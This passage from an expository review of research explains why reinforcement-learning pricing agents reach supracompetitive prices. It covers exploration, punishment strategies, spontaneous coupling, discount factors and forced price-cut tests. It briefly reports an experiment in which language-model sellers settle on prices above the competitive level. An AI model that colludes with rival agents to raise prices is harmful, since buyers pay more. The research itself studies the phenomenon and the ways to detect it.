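| 0.292 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Grim trigger can be an equilibrium with more exploration, up to ε of about 0.515, because its punishment lasts and so costs the undercutting seller more. Above that level, the rival's random choices produce a low price in more than a quarter of rounds. Even if the seller never undercut, high prices would last less than four rounds on average, so the future profit at stake is too small to deter undercutting.

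Den Boer and colleagues checked these thresholds in 1,000 simulated runs with gradually fading exploration, using α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁴. At that speed, ε falls to 0.515 in period 6,633 and 0.292 in period 12,308. Before period 6,633, a growing share of pairs always priced low. Grim trigger then began to spread slowly. Win-stay lose-shift remained negligible until period 12,308, when pairs began to adopt it.

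Even then, agents need luck to learn it. By period 12,308 most agents rate the low price higher in every state, so they usually reach the state where both priced high only if both pick the high price at random in the same round. The chance of this is about 2 percent in period 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent in period 40,000. Once in that state, an agent that prices high while its rival prices low will rate the high price lower than before. Both agents also have to switch to the high price at about the same time, because an agent that prices high alone earns only 0.1180.

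Exploration therefore has to fall far enough for punishment to be profitable, but slowly enough for the agents to learn it. When den Boer and colleagues varied the speed of this decline, β, about 55 percent of runs ended in grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift at β = 10⁻⁶. The share was 46 percent at β = 10⁻⁴ and 1 percent at β = 10⁻².

Extra exploration made the agents in *Collusion by mistake* more competitive, but it raised the profits of three sellers in the 2020 market. Memory may explain the difference. Agents without memory can learn from exploration only that undercutting is profitable, whereas agents with memory may also learn to punish it. In the 2023 market, agents that explored at random but had one round of memory and enough patience earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts.

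### One market with both mechanisms

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found punishment and learning failure in the same simulated financial market, under different conditions. In this market, several Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much to trade. Large orders push the price toward the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. The traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, although each could gain in any one period by trading aggressively.

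The Q-learning traders share the market with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and with investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the Q-learning traders' and noise traders' orders. The Q-learning traders never see each other's orders, and each knows only the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value.

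The agents learn to punish aggressive trading when there is little random trading and the investors who ignore news play a large part in the market. They can then infer fairly well from the last price whether the other agents traded cautiously. They keep trading cautiously as long as the price moves only moderately with the asset's value. If it moves sharply, they all switch to aggressive trading, which reduces everyone's profit. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

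The agents learn this behavior in stages. While their rivals still trade at random, aggressive trading earns the most, so all of them adopt it when exploration begins to fade. Aggressive trading then earns less because everyone is doing it. Occasional exploration reveals that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price movement, so the agents switch to it in those states. Cautious trading makes moderate movements more common, which returns the agents to the same states. After a sharp movement, aggressive trading remains the best choice, and it becomes the punishment.

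When random trading is heavy, or when few investors ignore news, agents can infer too little from the price about what the other agents did. Dou and colleagues proved that under these conditions even fully rational traders could not sustain collusion through a price trigger. Their Q-learning agents did not learn a price trigger either, but they still earned supracompetitive profits across a wide range of such markets.

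They did so because bad luck affects their estimates for longer than good luck. Suppose a cautious order always earns 1.0, while an aggressive order earns 0.1 or 2.1 with equal probability, an average of 1.1. The agent correctly estimates the aggressive order's profit at 1.1, has a learning rate of 0.3, and considers only current profit. After a good result, the estimate rises to 1.4, so the agent uses the order again and later results bring the estimate back down. After a bad result, the estimate falls to 0.8, so the agent switches to the cautious order and, apart from rare exploration, never learns that 0.8 is too low.

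Random trading makes the profit from aggressive orders vary more, so the agents are more likely to abandon those orders. Each agent makes this mistake separately, but they all end up trading as cautiously as if they had agreed to. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. They count both as collusion but acknowledge that the learning bias may not qualify under the definition that Calvano and colleagues use.

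Less random trading strengthens price-trigger collusion because prices become more informative, but it weakens the learning bias because unlucky results become less severe. Dou and colleagues found that when the agents use price triggers, their extra profit comes mainly from the investors who ignore news, whereas when the cause is learning bias, it comes mainly from the noise traders.

According to Dou and colleagues, the learning bias depends little on how often the agents explore and much more on the learning rate. A higher learning rate brings larger collusive profits because each unlucky result changes the agent's estimate more. In the example above, with a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate for the aggressive order would be 1.05 after a bad result, and the agent would keep using that order.

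## Does it matter what the agents update, and when?

Exploration determines which prices an agent tries, but the outcome also depends on whether the agent updates one estimate or all of them each round, whether its rival is still learning, and whether the two change prices at the same time. In the 2020 market, each agent updated one estimate at a time, and both learned and changed prices simultaneously. When later experiments altered these features, some of the high prices disappeared.

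### Correcting one estimate or all of them

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares the two ways of updating in a market where punishment is impossible. Two agents sell identical products that cost 2 to make. Buyers choose the cheaper one and pay at most 10, so 10 is the monopoly price. The agents choose among 100 prices, have no memory and optimize only for current profit. Competition should bring the price down to 2.03 or 2.13.

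The agents explored through optimistic initialization, with starting estimates between 10 and 20 when the largest possible profit was 8. Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each version:

| Estimates the agent corrects | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one for the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| All of them, from known demand and the rival's price | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
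| Those that conflict with downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

In the last version, the agent doesn't know the demand formula or the rival's price. It knows only that it would not have sold more at a higher price or less at a lower one. Suppose it charges 5 and sells nothing because its rival was cheaper. It would have sold nothing at 9 either, so it also lowers its estimate for 9. An agent with single-action updating leaves its estimate for 9 unchanged, perhaps at 15, and will try 9 later.

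In their longer paper, Asker and colleagues added sellers. With single-action updating, the price ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers, 72 percent of runs with three, 20 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. They also added random exploration for 10,000 rounds. The median price was 8.03 with the least exploration and 4.15 with the most, even though the agents that explored most were still choosing at random 40 percent of the time when exploration stopped. Prices fell far more when the agents knew that demand slopes downward.

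Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that single-action updating was not the cause, because their own randomly exploring agents also used it and still priced competitively. Asker and colleagues had kept the optimistic estimates even when they added random exploration.

Calvano and colleagues also noted that counterfactual updating relies on prior knowledge of the market. The agent must also assume that the rival would have charged the same price whatever the agent had charged. That assumption is safe within a round if both sellers choose at once, but the agent can't learn from it how the rival would respond in the next round.

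Asker and colleagues think some knowledge of demand is realistic, since even a simple shopkeeper draws conclusions about other prices from how much sells at one price. They expect real pricing software to fall between the two extremes. The two teams' results are compatible, because an agent needs accurate estimates for prices it does not normally charge, and it can get them from enough well-timed experiments or from knowledge of demand.

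Memory and patience also affect prices. Asker and colleagues shortened the list to 25 prices and let single-action agents see the last round's prices. The median price was 8.75 when the discount factor was 0, so that only current profit counted, and 10 when it was 0.95. The highest competitive price on this list is 2.51, so most of the increase above that level occurred even when future punishment carried no weight.

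Counterfactual updating did not restore competition among the patient agents. Their median price was 6.25, and none of the 100 runs ended below 5.01. These agents correctly calculate the current profit from undercutting, but they must add the value of the state that follows, which they rarely or never visit. So counterfactual updating would leave an entry like the 5.40 in the earlier Q-learning example uncorrected. Such errors can even make the agents respond to a forced price cut as if they were following a trigger strategy.

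### How the agents' estimates become linked

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza explain why single-action updating can keep two agents cooperating when neither can retaliate. Each agent has $2 and either pays it into a common pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally regardless of who paid in. Paying in counts as cooperating and keeping the money as defecting. At g = 1.8, an agent's payoffs are:

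| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| **Agent defects** | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning it earns more whatever the other agent does. But when Banchio and Mantegazza simulated memoryless Q-learning agents at high values of g, the agents cooperated most of the time, with brief spells of joint defection.

As a simplified example of how this happens, suppose the agents consider only the current payoff, and each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest payoff. Both cooperate until agent A defects at random in round 1. After that, both always take the action with the higher estimate.

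| Round | A's action | B's action | A's estimate for cooperating | A's estimate for defecting | B's estimate for cooperating | B's estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 3.60 | 3.65 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 3.60 | 2.83 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.70 | 3.28 |
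| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2.70 | 2.41 | 2.70 | 2.64 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.15 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 2.64 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.38 | 2.41 | 3.38 | 2.64 |

When A tries defecting, it receives 3.8, which makes defecting look better to A. B receives only 1.8, so it stops cooperating too. Joint defection yields only 2.0, which lowers both agents' estimates for defecting. Their estimates for cooperating do not change while they defect. By the end of round 4, cooperating looks better to both, and the payoff of 3.6 in round 5 confirms it.

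Either agent could now earn 3.8 by defecting against a cooperating partner, but its estimate for defecting is lower because it comes largely from rounds in which both defected. The agents experiment independently, but each agent's payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this linkage spontaneous coupling.

Counterfactual updating breaks the link. In round 2, A would also calculate that cooperating against a defector earns 1.8, which would lower its estimate for cooperating from 3.60 to 2.70. That is below its estimate of 2.83 for defecting, so A would keep defecting. B would do the same, and each agent's estimates would approach the true values against a defector, 1.8 for cooperating and 2.0 for defecting.

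To analyze the cycle mathematically, Banchio and Mantegazza assumed that updates are tiny and very frequent and that both agents start with the same estimates. The cycle then shrinks to a single point on the border where cooperating and defecting have equal estimates. Agents whose estimates reach this part of the border slide along it to that point, because each side pushes them back:

- Suppose g = 1.8, the exploration rate is 10 percent, and both estimates are about 3.51, which is their value at that point. When both agents favor cooperating, each defects at random in 5 percent of rounds. Defecting then earns 3.71 on average, 0.20 above the estimate. The estimate for defecting therefore rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 per round, times the learning rate.
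- When both favor defecting, they defect in 95 percent of rounds and earn 2.09 on average, 1.42 below the estimate. The estimate for defecting falls by 0.95 × 1.42 = 1.35 per round, times the learning rate.

One round of joint defection undoes about 134 rounds of joint cooperation, after allowing for the smaller changes in the estimate for cooperating. The agents therefore favor cooperating more than 99 percent of the time. At g = 1.2, where cooperating is less attractive, the same formulas give 86 percent.

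The cooperative point exists only when the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this threshold is two-thirds, far above the 10 percent or less that researchers usually choose. Even below the threshold, the agents may settle on defecting, depending on their starting estimates.

### The theorem on relative learning rates

Banchio and Mantegazza traced coupling to differences in how fast an agent corrects its estimates for different actions. An action's relative learning rate is the speed at which the agent corrects that action's estimate, divided by the sum of the speeds for all actions. If an agent updates only the action it takes, and explores by choosing at random between two actions 10 percent of the time, it corrects its estimate for the action it favors 19 times as often as for the other.

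An agent with equal relative learning rates provably learns its dominant strategy in any game that has a dominant-strategy equilibrium. This holds for any number of opponents, whatever learning methods they use. If another action does as well as the dominant strategy in some situations, the opponents must also keep playing every action with some minimum probability. Counterfactual updating equalizes the rates because it corrects every estimate in every round.

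In the market with 100 prices, no price is dominant, but a further theorem shows that if every seller has equal relative learning rates and explores only a little, the sellers can learn only the prices 2.03 or 2.13. This matches what Asker and colleagues found in simulations with counterfactual updating.

Unequal rates do not always lead to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that in every prisoner's dilemma, some range of unequal rates leads two identical agents with identical starting estimates to cooperate. When the starting estimates differ, the system can become chaotic, although in their simulations it stayed near a similar point.

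A more important limit is that the theorems cover agents without memory, so they cannot be used to determine whether agents that remember past prices have learned to punish. The median of 6.25 among patient agents shows that counterfactual updating does not guarantee competition when agents have memory and value future profits. Banchio and Mantegazza still call coupling a form of collusion, but it does not meet Harrington's definition because neither agent rewards or punishes the other.

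Coupling can also lead agents to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that bid on three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand keyword, which raised its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that auction operators tell bidders what alternative bids would have won and cost, so that the bidders' software can also update its estimates for bids it did not make.

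### Learning at the same time

Coupling in the prisoner's dilemma produces cycles, whereas about two-thirds of the sessions in the 2020 experiment ended at constant prices. *Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) offers an explanation for both. Each agent tests prices while its rival is doing the same, so it estimates its profits against an erratic rival. As both explore less, the rival becomes predictable, but the old estimates change slowly, and each agent may not learn that undercutting is now profitable.

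The 2020 market can illustrate the size of the error. Suppose two agents without memory, which care only about current profit, price at random for a long time and then always charge the price with the highest estimated profit. Against a random rival, the best price is 1.58, which earns 0.314 on average. Once both charge 1.58, each earns only 0.27, so the estimate falls and the agents try other prices. If both happen to reach 1.78, each earns 0.322, which is more than any estimate left over from the random phase. Once their estimates for 1.78 rise to 0.322, neither agent changes its price again. An agent that cut its price to 1.58 while the other stayed at 1.78 would earn 0.353, but neither agent's estimate for 1.58 is above 0.314.

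These agents explored thoroughly and still made the mistake, because they gathered all their evidence while the rival was also exploring. A longer random phase would only make the estimate of 0.314 more precise. Having one agent explore while the other kept to a settled policy would help more.

Lambin replicated the 2020 experiment using agents without memory and also found supracompetitive prices. He concludes that simultaneous experimentation and slow learning cause both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not sustain the prices. His replication conflicts with the 2020 team's report that agents without memory priced close to the competitive level. Even if he is right about those agents, his result shows only that high prices can arise without punishment. Punishment may still contribute to high prices among agents with memory.

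Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied agents that could not punish because they never saw the rival's price. Each agent treated its seller as a monopolist and tried to find the most profitable price by experiment. The agents used a method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which in its basic form gives each price the score

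average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current round and n is how many times the agent has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices the agent has rarely tried. The agent always charges the price with the highest score and chooses at random only to break ties.

In their simulated market, a seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Hansen and colleagues added random noise to profits and ran 500 simulations of 2 million rounds at each of several noise levels. The signal-to-noise ratio is higher when a single experiment reveals more about a price:

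| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median long-run price | Simulations with the two prices less than one cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Less noise led to higher prices because it made the agents' experiments more alike. UCB has almost no randomness of its own, so two agents with the same record of profits make the same choice. Hansen and colleagues proved this for a market with two prices and no noise. Each agent tries each price once in the first two rounds, so both then have identical records. From the third round on, they charge the same price, and the share of rounds with the low price shrinks toward zero.

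The demand formula shows why matching experiments mislead the agents. If an agent raises its price by 0.10 and its rival does not, the agent's demand falls by 0.09. If both raise their prices by 0.10, its demand falls by only 0.03. An agent that ignores its rival's price attributes this smaller loss to its own price increase, so it underestimates how much its own price affects demand. When the two prices always move together, demand looks like 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and the best price appears to be 0.80, which is the monopoly price.

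Hansen and colleagues then directly changed the correlation between the agents' experiments. When both agents explored by choosing random prices 1 percent of the time, the median price fell to 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one agent used UCB and the other copied its price, the median was between 0.65 and 0.80. This is good evidence that correlated experiments caused the high prices, since none of these agents could threaten another.

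Banchio and Mantegazza's agents also explored at random, yet they kept cooperating, possibly because they averaged their results differently. Hansen and colleagues' agents gave every past profit equal weight. A constant learning rate gives recent profits more weight, so a short spell of joint defection can quickly change which action looks best.

Correlated experiments seem to require very similar agents. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tested several methods that, like UCB, learn only from the seller's own profits. Of these, only UCB kept prices high, and only when every seller used the same version of it. Prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different methods, and UCB's effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

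However, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that independent experiments can also end in high prices. In that model, sellers first post random prices independently, then repeatedly fit a flawed model of demand and charge the price that looks best under it. If their initial prices fall within a certain region of similar prices, all the sellers end up charging more than the competitive price, with no communication or punishment.

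### Changing prices at different moments

Most of these experiments make the sellers change prices simultaneously, which real sellers rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller change its price at random moments. When one does, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability q, which ranges from 0 (they always move separately) to 1 (they always move together). The market is otherwise close to the 2020 one.

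The study compared agents with three levels of information. For agents that remembered nothing and explored at a constant rate, prices were high when q was large and exploration was low. At q = 0, profits were about as low as under competition. In a separate run with only two prices, the agents updated together 100,000 times and then switched to separate updates. After the switch, the cycles of joint high pricing stopped, and the agents priced low most of the time.

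In the prisoner's dilemma example, the agents can restore cooperation only by switching at nearly the same time. After round 4, both rate cooperating higher than defecting. Suppose only A can change its action at that point. It cooperates while B is still defecting, earns 1.8, and lowers its estimate for cooperating from 2.70 to 2.25. Defecting, at 2.41, now looks better, so A goes back to it. B earns 3.8 from defecting and has no reason to stop.

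By contrast, agents that could see the rival's current price kept very high profits even at q = 0, and their responses to forced price cuts still resembled punishment. When q was low, agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update showed hardly any punishment. Their profits were barely above those of agents that price at random, though still well above the competitive level.

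Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that high prices among agents without memory result from simultaneous price changes and are unlikely in ordinary retail markets. They favor the punishment explanation for agents that see current prices. Klein's sellers fit this pattern, since they took turns, saw the rival's current price and often learned to punish.

Conjeaud and colleagues also draw a lesson for regulation from Western Australia, which since 2001 has required petrol stations to change prices simultaneously once a day. The rule was meant to help drivers compare prices, but the researchers say most academic studies find that prices rose. They warn that combining simultaneous changes with full transparency makes algorithmic collusion more likely, and suggest that platforms give pricing software only averages of competitors' past prices.

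The evidence for punishment is weaker than the evidence against coupling. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten sessions per setting with these better-informed agents. They identified punishment from the shape of the price path and did not calculate whether the price cut lost money. Separate price changes also do not imply separate learning, because both agents still explored during the same long period and gradually stopped together. The outdated estimates that Lambin describes could therefore have survived even at q = 0.

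## What does changing the discount factor reveal?

A threat of lower prices later can deter a seller from undercutting its rivals only if the seller values later profits. An agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0 gives future profits no weight, so if it still charges a high price, a threat of retaliation cannot be the cause. As δ rises, losses from future retaliation weigh more, and threats can support higher prices. Several teams have therefore varied δ to see whether prices change with it.

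### How patient a seller must be

In the two-price market, the minimum δ follows from the profits. Suppose both sellers use grim trigger. A seller that keeps pricing high earns 0.3375 in every round, which is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. If it undercuts, it earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later round. After multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, undercutting does not pay if

0.3375 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.3679 + δ × 0.2229

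This gives δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3679 − 0.2229) = 0.0304/0.1450, or about 0.21.

Under win-stay lose-shift, a price cut gains 0.0304 and loses 0.1146 one round later, so deterring it requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.0304/0.1146, or about 0.265. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the same condition for any prisoner's dilemma when agents explore little.

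More exploration raises the threshold. Under den Boer and colleagues' formula, win-stay lose-shift needs a δ of at least about 0.39 if the rival prices at random in 10 percent of rounds, and about 0.61 if it does so in 20 percent. The scheme therefore becomes worth learning later for less patient agents, when they are exploring less.

With 15 prices, undercutting is more profitable. The best response to the monopoly price is about 1.66, which earns 0.412 for one round. Replacing 0.3679 with 0.412 raises the grim-trigger threshold to 0.39, in line with the roughly 0.40 that Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020. Lower prices are easier to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.54, the best price cut gains less than 0.002, and grim trigger could deter it at a δ of only about 0.05. That price corresponds to a profit gain of 25 percent, so a threat could still be sustaining a modest markup when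 δ is low, and only δ = 0 rules that out.

### Lowering δ in the standard market

When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ in their 2020 market, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35. The price grid alone could account for a gain of about 12 percent. The decline began while δ was still well above the minimum at which grim trigger can support the monopoly price.

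When δ fell below 0.35, however, the profit gain rose again slightly. Threats only get weaker as δ falls, so they cannot explain the rise. Calvano and colleagues suggested that δ also changes how fast the agents learn. When profits are steady, a Q-table entry equals 1/(1 − δ) times one round's profit, so the latest profit has a weight of roughly α(1 − δ). At α = 0.15, this is 0.0075 when δ is 0.95 and 0.15 when δ is 0. The less patient agent's estimates therefore depend much more on the last few rounds, which are unreliable while the rival is still exploring.

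Lowering the discount factor δ changes how the agents learn as well as how much they value future rewards, so some of the fall in prices could come from the change in learning. A cleaner experiment would lower the learning rate α along with δ to keep α(1 − δ) constant.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn varied δ in nearly the same market, with α fixed at 0.15, and found no rise at the low end:

| Discount factor δ | Approximate weight of the latest profit | Mean profit gain |
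|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 65% |

Every run was stopped after a million rounds, which may be why the profit gain at δ = 0.95 is below the 85 percent reported in 2020. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger could have supported the monopoly price, yet the agents reached a profit gain of only 23 percent. Agents may fail to learn a threat even when the discount factor is above the threshold at which it would work.

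Eschenbaum and Meylahn also tested Decentralized Q-learning, in which each agent keeps its policy fixed for a batch of rounds while it updates its estimates. With five prices, the mean profit gain rose from −3 percent at δ = 0.1 to 56 percent at δ = 0.9. This is better evidence for threats, because the agents do not have to learn while a rival's policy changes every few rounds. In some games, including pricing games similar to this one, the method provably reaches an equilibrium if the batches are long enough. The batches need to be longer at high δ, but the results were similar when the team adjusted the batch length.

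### Mistakes about the future also matter more at high δ

Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that agents must have learned more sophisticated strategies if they price competitively only when no other equilibrium exists. That conclusion is too strong, because a high discount factor (δ) also magnifies the agents' mistakes about what happens after a price cut.

Suppose that in the two-price market the rival would not retaliate at all, so an agent could undercut once and then go back to earning 0.3375 per round. The agent will still avoid the cut if it underestimates the value of the state that follows by more than

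(0.0304/0.3375) × (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.95, an error of 0.5 percent is enough to hide the profitable price cut. At δ = 0.35, the error would have to exceed 17 percent, and at δ = 0 no error about the future can hide it. Prices could therefore rise with δ even if the agents had learned no threats and were simply wrong about what follows a cut.

The experiments with memoryless agents have a similar limitation. In the 2020 market, these agents' profit gain was only slightly higher than the price grid would produce, although Lambin's replication found higher prices. Even if the 2020 result is right, the limitation remains, because an agent without memory is always in the same state. Its estimate of the future is the same whichever price it charges, so it cannot wrongly estimate that a price cut leads to a worse future. Removing memory also shrinks the Q-table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the agent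 randomly tries each entry about 225 times as often.

Both controls thus remove the threat and the possible mistake together. If prices fall, researchers cannot tell which one had kept them high.

High prices are more informative when they persist at a low δ. Calvano and colleagues (2023) varied δ in a market with identical products, using agents that remembered one round. Undercutting slightly nearly doubles a seller's profit, and competition then reduces that profit to almost nothing, so the grim-trigger threshold is about 0.5 at any price well above cost. Agents that explored only through optimistic starting estimates kept prices high even with δ close to 0, and they did not punish forced price cuts. Agents that explored at random priced competitively at low δ and charged more only as δ rose.

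The optimistic agents must have failed to learn, because they were too impatient for any threat to matter. For the randomly exploring agents, the same experiment rules out failures that would occur at any δ, but not mistaken beliefs about the future. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the 2023 team classified such agents' collusion as genuine partly because of this response to δ.

Optimistic estimates do not always prevent agents from learning a real scheme, either. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two agents that start by always pricing low can learn win-stay lose-shift without any random exploration, if some of their starting estimates are high enough and δ is above the threshold. However, both agents in the proof share one Q-table, which makes coordination easier because they always change policy at the same moment.

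### Profits that arrive too late

Den Boer and colleagues raised a different objection, which concerns how far ahead an agent with δ = 0.95 effectively looks. They calculated the round after which all remaining profits together make up less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total. The lowest possible profit per round is 0.0911 and the highest is 0.4270. Even if a seller earned the lowest profit before that round and the highest afterward, the condition would hold once

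0.95ᵀ ≤ 0.001 × 0.0911/0.4270 = 0.000213

The first round that meets this condition is T = 165. The agents in the 2020 market took at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so the high profits they eventually earned add almost nothing to the discounted total they are meant to maximize. In the published version of their article, den Boer and colleagues conclude that when Q-learning does reach a collusive equilibrium, it takes so long that the result no longer matters for the discounted profit the firm wants to maximize.

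During the first 165 rounds, the agents have hardly begun to learn. Even on the 2020 study's fastest schedule for reducing exploration, they price at random in more than 164 of those rounds on average. Whether they earn more than the competitive profit in that time depends on the permitted prices.

Den Boer and colleagues spaced 15 prices evenly around the competitive price, from about 1.06 to 1.89. Two sellers choosing randomly from these prices earn 0.172 per round on average, more than 22 percent below the competitive profit. The early gains in the 2020 market, where random pricing earned more than competitive pricing, therefore come from the experimenters' choice of prices.

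This does not explain the high prices at the end of learning. In a 2020 robustness check, Calvano and colleagues extended the price range downward to just below cost. The final profit gain fell but stayed above 60 percent.

A higher δ would make later profits count. For the horizon to reach 400,000 rounds, δ would have to be about 0.99998. But den Boer and colleagues found that in their two-price simulations, the share of runs that ended in grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift fell toward zero as δ approached 1, even though threats should in theory be very effective when δ is that high. The share still fell toward zero when they made exploration fade ten times more slowly.

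They suggest that the Q-table entries have to rise too far. Pricing high forever is worth 6.75 at δ = 0.95 but almost 17,000 at δ = 0.99998, and the agents stop exploring before their estimates reach that value. In the 15-price market, the profit gain also declined as δ neared 1 but remained between 70 and 90 percent. A high profit gain at the end of a run therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents are still learning punishment schemes at such a high δ.

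### The firm's patience and the agent's setting

The horizon objection treats 0.95 as the firm's discount factor, but no ordinary firm is that impatient. If a round lasts a day, δ = 0.95 makes a dollar due in a year worth less than a millionth of a cent today. Den Boer and colleagues note that an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent corresponds to a daily δ of 0.9999. Shorter rounds make the mismatch worse. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) calculates that a δ of 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷, and avoids the problem by using agents that maximize average profit without discounting.

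The discount factor of 0.95 makes more sense as a setting of the learning rule. A patient firm might choose an agent with that setting because it learns better than one with δ close to 1. Whether the eventual high profits matter to the firm then depends mostly on how long a round lasts. At one minute per round, 400,000 rounds take about nine months, which is soon enough for the firm to care about the result, but at one hour per round they take 46 years.

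Frick argues that a round must last long enough for buyers to respond to the new price, so one-minute rounds are unrealistic for many goods. Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that financial markets are an exception, since millions of trades can happen there within days or hours, but they cautioned that their model would need changes to describe such markets. For ordinary retail, Frick's objection is a strong reason to doubt that a firm would profit from letting Q-learning agents learn from scratch in a live market.

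It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the finished policies contain threats. A frozen policy responds to a price cut the same way no matter how long it took to learn, and a firm can evaluate that response with its own discount factor. Against win-stay lose-shift, for example, a single price cut loses money for any firm with a δ above 0.265, including one far more patient than the agent.

Some newer experiments separate the objective from the learning rule. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the sellers are language models that receive δ in their written instructions. In a representative run with δ = 0.95, they settled at prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, while in ten runs with δ = 0 they settled at the competitive price of 1.47. These agents do not use a Q-table, so δ cannot change the speed of Q-learning. But they might still react to the wording of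 the instruction without working out whether a price cut would be profitable.

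## What does the response to a forced price cut prove?

Varying the discount factor cannot show whether a threat of punishment is real or the agents mistakenly expect one, so the evidence for punishment comes mainly from the forced-deviation test. In the 2020 experiment, when one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own. Both prices then recovered, and the cut usually lost money for the agent that made it. Calvano and colleagues inferred that their agents had learned to punish undercutting. This inference holds only if agents without a reward-punishment scheme would respond differently.

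### A pair that passes the test by accident

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a counterexample in their two-price market. They write C (for "comply") for the high price and D (for "defect") for the low one, and name a strategy by its four choices, in the order of the rows below. Seller 1 plays CCDC and seller 2 plays CDCC:

| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
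| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | low |
| low, high | low | high |
| low, low | high | high |

Without intervention, both sellers keep pricing high. In this example, an experimenter forces seller 1 to price low in round 1. In round 2, seller 1 is in the row "low, high" and prices low again, while seller 2 is in the row "high, low" and also prices low. In round 3, both are in the row "low, low" and return to the high price. Seller 1 gains 0.0304 in the first round and loses 0.1146 in the second, so the cut loses money at any discount factor above 0.265. As in the 2020 experiment, the rival's price fell, both prices recovered and the deviation was unprofitable.

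The result is different if the experimenter forces seller 2 to cut. Seller 1 is then in the row "high, low", where it prices high, so it does not respond. Seller 2 goes back to the high price on its own and keeps the extra 0.0304. It would earn more by staying at the low price, because seller 1 would stay in the same row and keep pricing high. Seller 2 would then earn 0.3679 in every round instead of 0.3375, while seller 1's profit would fall to 0.1180. Seller 2 fails to make a profitable price cut, so the collusion is spurious by the usual definition.

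The test still gave the correct result for seller 1. Seller 1 can earn more than 0.3375 only by pricing low while seller 2 prices high, and seller 2 always prices low in the next round, which leaves seller 1 with at most 0.2229. At δ = 0.95, no plan of any length makes deviating profitable for seller 1. The high price therefore depends on a threat from seller 2 and an oversight by seller 1, and forcing only seller 1 to deviate reveals only the threat.

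Such pairs are common among the possible strategies. Of the 256 pairs in the two-price market, 64 keep both prices high once they are high. Ten of those produce the expected pattern when seller 1 cuts its price, but in seven of the ten, seller 2 could undercut forever without seller 1 responding. The other three, which include the pair of win-stay lose-shift sellers, produce it whichever seller cuts. In these three, neither seller can gain by leaving the high price, for the reason just given. So with two prices, testing both sellers would remove every false positive.

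The pattern can also miss a real threat. Two grim-trigger sellers deter each other completely, but after a forced cut their prices never recover.

Learning reaches some strategies more often than others, so these counts cannot show how often trained agents pass by accident. In one batch of 1,000 simulated runs with two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that both sellers were pricing high about 75 percent of the time at the end, but only about 43 percent of the runs had ended in grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. So much of the high pricing came from other pairs of strategies, some of which may not deter price cuts.

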